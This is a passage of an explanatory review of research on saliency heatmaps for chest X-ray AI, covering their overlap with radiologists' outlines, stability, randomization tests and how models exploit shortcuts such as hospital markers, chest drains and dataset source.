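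With DenseNet-121, CAM passed for two of the remaining seven findings and Grad-CAM for four. On pneumonia, CAM did no better than a moved box. Grad-CAM did better than the moved box on IoU, but not when Qiu divided the overlap by the area of the map's box alone. When Qiu applied the same test to the CheXlocalize outlines, the second group of radiologists passed for between four and seven findings, depending on how he set up the comparison, while CAM and Grad-CAM passed for two or three. The pneumonia result is less certain than the overall pattern because each finding has only 79 to 180 boxes. Also, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the label.

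Qiu's measurements also show that a small technical choice can easily change the ranking of methods. At the usual threshold, half of the map's range, the median CAM box was 5.9 times as large as the expert's, and the median Grad-CAM box was 2.8 times as large. Raising the CAM threshold to three quarters, with the same network and maps, reduced its boxes to about 1.5 times the size of the expert's. The share of boxes reaching an IoU of 0.1 then rose from 53% to 59%, but the share reaching 0.5 fell from 14% to 6%. Published hit or overlap figures are therefore hard to compare unless the papers state their thresholds.

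Pneumonia remains hard to outline, even for newer kinds of model. *Teaching AI Stepwise Diagnostic Reasoning with Report-Guided Chain-of-Thought Learning* (2025) describes a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, trained on the RSNA boxes to predict where pneumonia lies. Its average IoU was 0.31, compared with 0.15 for the best general-purpose model tested. The evaluation data included altered copies of the radiographs, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from other studies. Still, even a model trained for the task had low overlap with the experts' boxes, so some of the poor overlap in heatmap studies probably reflects the difficulty of saying where a pneumonia ends.

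### When the network or the image changes slightly

Arun and colleagues trained the same network twice from different random starting points and called the agreement between the two sets of heatmaps "repeatability". They called the agreement between heatmaps from two different network designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121, "reproducibility". They measured both with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images.

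For pneumonia, XRAI was the most stable method. Its maps had an average similarity of 0.84 when the same network was retrained and 0.75 between networks of different designs. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many slightly noisy copies of the image, scored 0.27 and 0.18. Grad-CAM scored above the researchers' minimum of 0.5 in both comparisons for pneumonia, but below it in both for pneumothorax. Two copies of a network trained on pneumothorax outlines agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98.

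Grad-CAM did even worse on a vision transformer. Wollek and colleagues compared 1,000 maps of pneumothorax and found that Grad-CAM maps from models of the same design had an average similarity of only 0.12, while their attention-based maps reached 0.57. Accuracy can also vary between models of the same design. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that overlap with regions marked by experts varied substantially over five training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

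Unstable maps can still be correct. Two networks can reach the same accuracy by weighting image features differently, and faithful maps should then differ, as Arun and colleagues acknowledge. But if the colour moves to a new place on the same radiograph after a software update, while the score hardly changes, the doctor can't tell whether the network now weights features differently or the map is wrong.

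A stricter check keeps the network fixed and alters the radiograph. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) used 191,229 chest radiographs and seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and XRAI. They subtly altered the radiographs to change either the network's prediction or the map, then calculated how closely changes in one followed changes in the other. This measure, defined in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2023), is a correlation from −1 to 1, so a map that changed exactly in step with the prediction would score 1.

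The best method scored 0.25 when the alterations targeted the prediction and 0.12 when they targeted the map. The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without knowing how it worked. They lowered its AUROC by 8.6% without changing its heatmaps. Two radiologists who looked at 270 pairs of images identified the altered ones less than 45% of the time.

These alterations were designed to break the link between map and prediction, and ordinary radiographs contain nothing like them. The low correlations therefore show that the link can break without anyone noticing, but they don't measure how often this happens in a hospital. The possibility is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the map to check the score, because the score can get worse while the map looks normal.

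### The randomization test

A map should also depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). According to *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), they found that many popular methods were insensitive to random changes in a model's weights or in its training labels. Adebayo later helped Arun and colleagues apply the weight test to chest radiographs. It runs as follows:

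1. Compute the map for a radiograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same radiograph.
3. Do the same to the next block of layers down, then the next, until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.
5. Compare the final similarity with a pass mark. Arun and colleagues took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network and used their average similarity.

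A heatmap method passes if erasing the network's training produces a heatmap that resembles the original no more than another patient's heatmap does. If it resembles the original more closely than that, much of the heatmap must come from the radiograph itself, such as its edges, and would look much the same whatever the network had learned.

In the version with labels, researchers shuffle the labels, train a network on them, and check whether its heatmaps differ from those of the network trained on the correct labels.

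The randomization test is easy to pass. For a network such as CheXNet, the map is a weighted sum of feature maps, so new random weights will almost inevitably scramble it. When Chapagai and colleagues randomized only the last layer of their DenseNet-121, the average correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps fell to 0.03. Their vision transformer also passed, but neither model's maps were much use for spotting wrong predictions, which is what a doctor wants them for.

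A failure is harder to interpret, and Arun and colleagues' results on pneumonia show why. They also checked whether maps from the trained network marked the pneumonia boxes better than maps from the randomized network.

| Method | Test on pneumothorax | Test on pneumonia | Which network's maps marked pneumonia better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | trained |
| Guided Grad-CAM | pass | pass | trained |
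| Guided backpropagation | pass | pass | no difference |
| Plain gradient | fail | pass | trained |
| SmoothGrad | fail | pass | randomized |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | fail | pass | randomized |
| Integrated Gradients | fail | fail | no difference |
| XRAI | fail | fail | trained |

XRAI failed on both diseases, yet its maps marked pneumonia better when the network was trained, so training clearly affected them. XRAI plausibly failed because it colours whole regions of the image. If the region boundaries don't change, the map keeps much of its structure even when the ranking of the regions changes. SmoothGrad passed on pneumonia, although its maps marked the disease better after the researchers had erased what the network had learned. A doctor would want to know whether training makes the maps better at marking disease, and for these two methods the test results are almost the reverse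 of the answer.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images and the pass mark. Three methods that failed on pneumothorax passed on pneumonia. *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024) reports that Integrated Gradients and XRAI both passed a sensitivity test on images of bones and joints. The pass mark also differs between methods, and it is easier to meet for a method whose maps look alike for all patients than for one whose maps vary a lot. A failure is therefore a good reason to look closer, but it can't by itself show that a map doesn't depend on the network.

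### What poor overlap can mean

A saliency heatmap can correctly show what the network used and still score badly against radiologists' outlines, because the network may have used something outside them. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which suggests that the patient has a pneumothorax but may lie mostly outside the radiologist's outline of it. If a network relied on the tube, a faithful heatmap should colour the tube and would therefore score badly on overlap. They also note that low lung volumes and a film taken with a portable machine suggest a patient in a hospital bed, who is more likely to have pneumonia. Lung volume is even harder to show on a heatmap because it has no single location to colour.

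Poor overlap may therefore occur because the network relies on the wrong evidence, because the map misrepresents the evidence the network uses, or both. The Stanford researchers describe rejecting a sound model because of a bad map as their nightmare scenario, and they concluded that overlap scores can't tell the two causes apart.

Comparing several heatmap methods on one network can partly separate the maps' errors from the network's. In Arun and colleagues' study, the pneumonia scores ran from 0.160 to 0.519 for maps of the same trained network. The network's evidence was the same for every method, so unusual evidence can't explain the spread. Some of the maps must have been poor guides to the disease because of flaws in the maps themselves, such as pixel-level noise. The comparison doesn't show how much of the best map's remaining error comes from the network.

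Good overlap also doesn't show that a heatmap explains the classifier. Qiu built a map without using the classifier at all, by comparing each patch of a radiograph with the same patch in 1,000 others and highlighting whatever looked unusual. Averaged over the eight findings, this map reached an IoU of 0.1 in 50% of cases, compared with 48% for CAM and 53% for Grad-CAM. It marked disease about as well as the standard methods, even though it contains no information about the classifier and so can't explain it.

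Qiu then multiplied this map by one that did come from the classifier. The combined map reached an IoU of 0.1 in 60% of cases, the best result. He also measured faithfulness by hiding patches of the image and checking whether the classifier's score changed most where the map was hottest. On this test the combined map came last, behind both CAM and Grad-CAM. It would be the best choice for directing a reader's eye to an opacity. But a manufacturer that tuned its overlay to match radiologists' outlines could likewise end up with a map that looks right more often and gives the doctor less chance of noticing what the classifier relied on.

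## When have chest X-ray models relied on features that have nothing to do with pneumonia?

Researchers have found chest X-ray models relying on metal markers, lettering, the position of the patient's shoulders and the presence of a chest drain. In most of these cases, they first noticed a score that looked too good or that dropped sharply at another hospital. Heatmaps often highlighted a likely feature but couldn't confirm that the model relied on it, because a feature can correlate with the disease in the training data without affecting the model's answers. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that a model may encode which hospital took an image without using that information for its diagnosis. To show that a model relies on a feature, researchers have to change the feature, or its link with the disease, and see whether the model's output or accuracy changes.

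### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 radiographs from three American sources. These were the original CheXNet collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The hospital's labelling program also counted pneumonia when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

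The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then measured each network's AUROC for pneumonia on images not used in training.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

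The network trained on images from both hospitals scored an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test images. That score is suspicious because, at each hospital separately, the network did only about as well as one trained on that hospital alone. Pooling can raise the score without the network reading lungs any better, because many comparisons then pair a Mount Sinai patient with an NIH patient, and the hospital alone is a strong clue to which one has pneumonia. Zech and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.861 by ranking the pooled images by hospital alone. Roughly nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and roughly eight in ten of the other radiographs came from the NIH, so a program that diagnosed pneumonia in every Mount Sinai patient and no NIH patient would be right most of the time.

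Shortcuts like this arise because training rewards anything that brings the predictions closer to the labels. The odds of pneumonia were about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, a ratio of about 43. A network that can recognise the hospital therefore reduces its errors by adding about 3.8, the natural logarithm of 43, to the score z of every Mount Sinai radiograph, whatever the lungs look like. This adjustment is correct for those two hospitals but has no basis at a third. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) explain in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* that networks also tend to learn simple features first. A network is therefore likely to learn to detect a bright piece of metal before a faint opacity, which is a more complex feature.

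Zech and colleagues next trained a network to recognise which hospital a radiograph came from. It correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Heatmaps computed with the CAM method for individual radiographs highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Because these heatmaps came from the network that identified hospitals, they show that the token was available as a shortcut, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

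An experiment with the training data provided the missing evidence about the hospital's influence. The researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from each hospital. In every group, 5% of the patients had pneumonia. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
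|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the share of pneumonia differed between hospitals, the better the networks did on the pooled images, while their results in Indiana tended to get worse. When the shares were equal, the gap between the two tests disappeared. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, though it doesn't show which features they used to identify the hospital. The Indiana figures are also imprecise, because that collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

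A model can use a shortcut and still be the best one available. In the original comparison, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUROC in Indiana, 0.815, although the small number of cases makes its lead uncertain. The harm is that a hospital that bought the software because of the 0.931 figure would get a much less accurate product than it expected.

Training and using a model within one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable scans from the inpatient wards from those from the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black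 and white reversed.

Later work on pneumonia has studied other features that reveal how and where staff took the image. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) concerns the direction of the beam, which usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand and from front to back in those who can't. A pneumonia classifier trained to ignore this direction did better at an outside hospital than a standard one. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines which components of newer models respond to hospital codes stamped in the corner of the image. It describes how relying on these codes could plausibly cause harm if a large referral hospital trains a model on stamped images and a district clinic whose scanner stamps nothing then uses it to screen for pneumonia or tuberculosis.

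### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups built COVID-19 detectors using positive radiographs from one collection and negative ones from another, which made the link between source and label even stronger. Joseph Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this "worst-case confounding", because a model can succeed by recognising the collection without learning anything about the disease.

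In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt COVID-19 detectors to find out what the models had learned. One dataset combined 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites with negatives from the NIH collection. The other took both positives and negatives from the Valencia region of Spain, which the researchers expected to be safer. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on new images from the same dataset and on images from the other one. They report that networks trained on either dataset had AUROCs of 0.99 or higher on the familiar source but only 0.70 to 0.76 on the unfamiliar one, losing about half of their advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

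The gap could have had other explanations. For example, the images from publications might have shown unusually obvious disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and clear lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler networks did no better.

The researchers then made heatmaps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many real radiographs as baselines instead of one black image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted side markers, arrows, the diaphragm and the edges of the image. On one positive radiograph, the hottest regions were the bottom corners, outside the lungs.

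As a check, the team trained a generative adversarial network, which produces artificial images, to make negative radiographs resemble positive ones and vice versa. The network changed the whiteness of the lungs, so the data did contain real signs of disease. But it also added and removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders.

To test whether the network relied on these features, the researchers edited the radiographs by hand. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive image's marker raised the negative image's score z from −13.86 to −0.01, which increased the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of the random patches had as large an effect. The opposite swap lowered the positive image's score from 10.00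 to 4.37, more than any random patch did, but the probability stayed at almost 99%. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to lie in positive images, raised its score by about 6.5, but the probability was still below 1%. The edits show that the network used these features, though a single edit could leave its final answer unchanged.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that shortcuts can still work on X-rays from another hospital, so a good result there is less reassuring than it seems. Networks could recognise the direction of the beam and the patient's sex in both datasets, and the difference in shoulder position also occurred in both. Some of the remaining 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts, and the researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

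Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, had already shown the weakness of such data without using a heatmap. They shrank radiographs from four public collections to 360 pixels on the shorter side and covered the centre with a black square of up to 300 pixels, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. It distinguished every pair of collections with an AUROC of at least 0.92. The COVID-19 images for most published detectors all came from one of these collections, so a network could have separated sick patients from healthy ones without using the lungs.

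In a further experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to recognise COVID-19 images but held out one of the three collections of negative images for testing. The AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.68, and the network labelled nearly everything as COVID-19. The researchers suspect that it had learned what the negative images in training looked like and treated anything unfamiliar as COVID-19. The AUROC was lowest on a collection of children's radiographs, which looked least like the negatives in training. The researchers would have had no reason to suspect this problem if they had tested only on familiar collections.

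These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was rare or nonexistent, although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, perhaps only for research. A year into the pandemic, a review found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason.

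### Age, sex and signs of treatment

A hospital's patients differ in age, sex and treatment, and these attributes can also become shortcuts. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) first tested how well networks could predict such attributes from a radiograph. In 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, the AUROC was 0.97 for having a pacemaker, 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for obesity. For age it was only 0.72, but it was 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.95 in CheXpert, two much larger public datasets. Grad-CAM maps highlighted breast tissue and shoulder blades when the network predicted sex, and bones and joints when it predicted age.

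Next, the researchers created the fault on purpose. They selected training patients so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly. For example, everyone with the disease was of one sex and everyone without it was of the other. They then tested the network on patients in whom the attribute and the diagnosis were unrelated. When the attribute was sex, the AUROC for pneumonia was 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.63 in CheXpert, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for networks trained on balanced data. For heart failure in the hospital's own patients, it was 0.66, compared with 0.81.

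Skewing the data by whether patients had a pacemaker made no measurable difference, although a model can recognise a pacemaker about as easily as a patient's sex. Only 9% of the patients had one, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. The result is still a reason not to assume that a model uses every feature it can recognise.

No ordinary hospital has data this skewed, so the results show how much a network can depend on a shortcut, but not how much a typical pneumonia model depends on the patient's sex. Some associations are also worth learning. Older people are at greater risk of pneumonia, so a model that uses age can be more accurate wherever that holds, even though age is not a sign of infection. Several of the same researchers later showed deliberately biased models to clinicians in a 2023 trial.

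Jabbour and colleagues partly prevented the damage caused by age-skewed training data. They first trained a network to detect pneumonia using data without the skew, then retrained only its last layer to detect heart failure using the skewed data. Its AUROC for heart failure was 0.84, compared with 0.66 after ordinary training on the skewed data.

Chest drains cause the same fault in models that detect pneumothorax. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite a network trained on the NIH collection that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found a similar drop in performance in both the NIH collection and CheXpert.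 Such a model works best for patients whom doctors have already treated, and it may miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

### Foundation models and vision-language models

Newer models learn from larger and more varied data but can still rely on irrelevant features. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that learn by matching images with text, such as radiology reports. Five detected pneumothorax better when a drain was visible. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because it detected pneumothorax no better than guessing in a separate test on MIMIC-CXR.

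The size of the gap depends on how researchers use the model and on the quality of the drain labels. Pedersen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on image features from MedCLIP, one of the six, and found AUROCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But a program had labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax, and three of the five images that the researchers inspected showed a drain that the program had missed.

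Another disease in the same patient can also act as a shortcut. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) built a tool that adds a chosen disease to a normal radiograph, then measured how the edit changed models' scores for other diseases. They tested four models, including two foundation models, which are trained on large datasets as a basis for many tasks. Adding a different disease raised the scores of one foundation model, ElixrB, for pneumonia and pulmonary oedema by 58 to 75 percentiles. The scores of the other, Ark+, changed least of the four, though an added lung mass still raised them for every finding. The researchers suspect that these models give sicker-looking patients higher scores for everything.

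That explanation fits, but the experiment can't fully rule out ordinary confusion. Fluid from heart failure looks like pneumonia to radiologists too, so some rise in the pneumonia score is understandable. For most kinds of edit, the tool also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50% of cases without being instructed to. Changes in unrelated scores, such as the hernia score after the tool adds oedema, are better evidence of a shortcut.

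Models that answer written questions about a radiograph can use a shortcut outside the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, put 2,548 yes-or-no questions to eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download. They then swapped each radiograph for another patient's and kept the question the same. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question, whichever radiograph it received. A language model that never saw a radiograph got 55.3% of the questions right, compared with 47.9% for LLaVA-Med-7B and 46.6% for Mistral-Small-4.

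The language model's advantage came partly from the questions. It scored 91.8% on a group of 452 questions in which every finding was present, so "yes" was always the correct answer. On questions about whether a finding was present, its balanced accuracy was 49.4%, no better than guessing.

Three of the vision-language models did use the image, but when the researchers substituted a radiograph with the opposite label, these models still gave the same answer in about half of the cases they had originally got right. In a balanced test of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. These results don't cover the strongest commercial models, but they show that a high score on such questions is poor evidence that a model's answers are based on the lungs.

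### Localized and diffuse shortcuts

A faithful heatmap can highlight a localized shortcut, such as a metal token or a chest drain, because it occupies a specific part of the radiograph. Diffuse shortcuts, such as exposure or sharpness, affect the whole image, so there is no particular region to highlight.

Jabbour and colleagues tested a shortcut spread across the whole image by smoothing every radiograph with either a weaker or a stronger filter. They tied the filter's strength to the diagnosis of heart failure in the training data but not in the test data. The network became significantly worse at diagnosing heart failure when the two strengths were easy for a network to tell apart (AUROC 0.98), but not when they were hard to tell apart (AUROC 0.73).

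Diffuse shortcuts also occur in data that nobody has deliberately altered. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed which images were labeled COVID-19 in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had neither problem. Some shortcut cues may be too subtle for people to see, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025).

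Suppose a diffuse shortcut, such as a hospital's X-ray exposure, adds 3 to every cell of the CAM. The map's average is the model's logit z minus the bias b, so z also rises by 3. If z was −2, the probability of pneumonia goes from 12% to 73%. Software that stretches each map from its lowest to its highest value will still draw the same picture. Software that sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum will spread the colour more widely, which a doctor could mistake for extensive disease.

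Boland and colleagues planted both widespread and localised shortcuts in training images and found that they affected different layers of the network. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, noise spread over the image showed up in early layers and a small coloured square in later ones. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in MedCLIP. Drains showed up in later layers, like the square. Differences between two makes of scanner seemed to show up in early layers, like the noise, but images from one make also carried an "R" in the corner, so the researchers couldn't tell which kind of shortcut they had found.

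One radiograph can contain both a distinct marker of its hospital, such as a metal token, and subtler clues spread across the image. In Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospitals, an average of 36 of the 49 cells in the heatmap were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. So many cells counted towards the NIH that the researchers had to subtract the map's mean to make the token stand out. The published heatmaps therefore leave out much of the evidence from the rest of the image, most of which would have remained even if the token had been covered.

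## Can a heatmap reveal that a model or a single prediction is wrong?

Developers and doctors use heatmaps to look for different errors. Before releasing a model, a developer can look through hundreds of maps to find out whether the model relies on a shortcut. A doctor sees one map and has to decide whether to believe the result for one patient, so she needs a warning if that prediction is wrong.

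Heatmaps can reveal that a model is flawed without showing which of its predictions are wrong. Suppose a network has learned to report pneumonia whenever a certain hospital's metal marker appears on the radiograph. Faithful heatmaps would colour the marker on every radiograph from that hospital, so a developer who looked through them would find the fault. But they would colour it whether or not the patient had pneumonia, so a doctor couldn't use them to tell which of the network's answers were wrong.

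### Planted shortcuts

To test whether heatmaps expose a shortcut, researchers need a model they know relies on one. They usually create such a model by adding a mark to the training images of a single class.

For *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on CheXpert radiographs. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 20% and 100% of the positive images. The test images had the same marks in the same proportions, so the AUROC rose with the share of marked images, reaching almost 1 when every positive image had a mark. The faulty networks would therefore have looked better if judged by accuracy alone.

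The researchers then measured how much of the mark fell among the 10% of pixels that each map highlighted most. They used only radiographs on which adding or removing the mark changed the network's answer, so the mark certainly affected those answers. SHAP highlighted the tag extremely well but the lines poorly, probably because a small tag fits inside one of the patches that SHAP scores and long lines don't. Attri-Net, a network designed to compute its scores from its own maps, did best overall and was the only method to highlight the lines clearly. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, did poorly. Guided backpropagation highlighted the mark about as much when the network had never learned to use it as when it had.

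Grad-CAM can do much better when the mark is easier to locate. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier of ordinary photographs that learned to label any image with a white square in the corner as a car. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the square in every marked test image, and on the same empty corner in 92% of images without the square. A bright square in a fixed position is easy to locate on Grad-CAM's coarse grid, and the experimenters knew which corner to check.

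### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer checking a new model usually doesn't know which shortcut it might have learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand radiographs, knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the mark, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the marked class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

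They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, to compare each map with an ideal map that coloured only the mark. The results for tagged hand radiographs were as follows.

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that ignored the tag |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

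Someone who knew about the tag and chose tagged images to inspect could see it highlighted in the maps. But maps from sound networks also highlighted it, only somewhat less. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Colour on a tag is therefore a reason to test the model, for example by editing the tag out, but doesn't by itself show that the model relies on the tag. For the blurred background, maps from faulty networks scored only 0.13 to 0.21 on hand radiographs, so they barely revealed it even to people who knew it was there.

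The researchers also considered a developer who sees only images without the tag. They compared maps from faulty and sound networks on such images and found a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The maps from the first three methods did differ, but a difference of this size needn't indicate a fault. Arun and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps for pneumonia had a similarity of only 0.27 after they retrained the same network on the same data. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps could not reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way of scoring explanation methods and argues that some may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown.

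In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. People who saw only a faulty classifier's answers gave it a median rating of 4, while those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a 3, with or without the warning. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance. Identifying dog breeds requires no medical knowledge, so radiologists might do better on their own images.

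### Better diagnosis, worse maps

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that in a simple artificial task, a network that stopped using a shortcut also produced better-looking maps. The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, but during training it could also get the answer from which bottom corner contained a small box. When the researchers switched the corners for testing, the network got every answer wrong, and its maps highlighted the corners. Training methods that moved the highlighting to the crosses also made its answers more accurate.

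The researchers then tested pneumonia detection, using the RSNA radiographs and boxes. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one beam direction, and in the test data most came from the other. An ordinary network reached an AUROC of only 0.20, far below chance, because it relied on beam direction, which was misleading in the test data. The same design reached 0.76 when beam direction was not linked to disease. The researchers also trained networks with several methods meant to make them ignore everything outside the radiologists' boxes. One, ActDiff, trains the network to compute the same internal features when the area outside the box is scrambled. Another, GradMask, penalises gradients outside the box.

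| Training method | AUROC for pneumonia | IoU of map and box |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.08 |

These maps came from Integrated Gradients. The network that diagnosed best had the lowest overlap, so a developer choosing by overlap would have rejected it for one that did no better than guessing. All three overlaps are so low that their order may mean little, and the researchers caution that their datasets were small and that the reversal between training and testing was extreme. Still, the experiment shows that diagnosis can improve greatly without the maps looking any better.

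One possible reason is that a network can find a shortcut inside the lungs as well as outside them. Beam direction, for instance, changes how the whole chest looks, so colour over the lungs doesn't rule out that the model is relying on it. *Mask of Truth* makes a similar point about photographs of the eye, where a model may use the correct region without using the correct feature.

### Pooling the maps of many patients

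Viviano and colleagues averaged the maps from their pneumonia networks over 500 test images, since single maps might have been hard to interpret. The averages showed that the ordinary network trained on skewed data gave more weight to the shoulders and abdomen than the one trained without the skew. This kind of comparison is possible for a developer but not for a doctor with one patient.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* turns the idea into a statistical test. The researchers trained one network to detect fluid around the lung, using CheXpert data in which 99.5% of the patients with fluid were women and 99.5% of those without it were men. They trained a second network on balanced data and a third to recognise the patient's sex. For each network, they divided the Grad-CAM maps into regions, ranked the regions by how strongly the maps highlighted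 them, and took each region's median rank across the test radiographs.

If the first network relied on sex, its ranking should correlate with the sex network's ranking even after controlling for the balanced network's ranking. It did, with partial correlations of 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. The correlations moved towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. The method can therefore detect a shortcut that nobody could see on an individual map, but only if someone already suspects sex and has enough balanced data to train a comparison network.

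Another approach can be used without suspecting a particular shortcut beforehand. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of many images into groups of similar ones. One group might consist of maps that highlight a corner of the film. A person still has to look at the groups and recognise which reflect a shortcut, and a shortcut spread over the whole image may not form a recognisable group.

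### A warning for one patient

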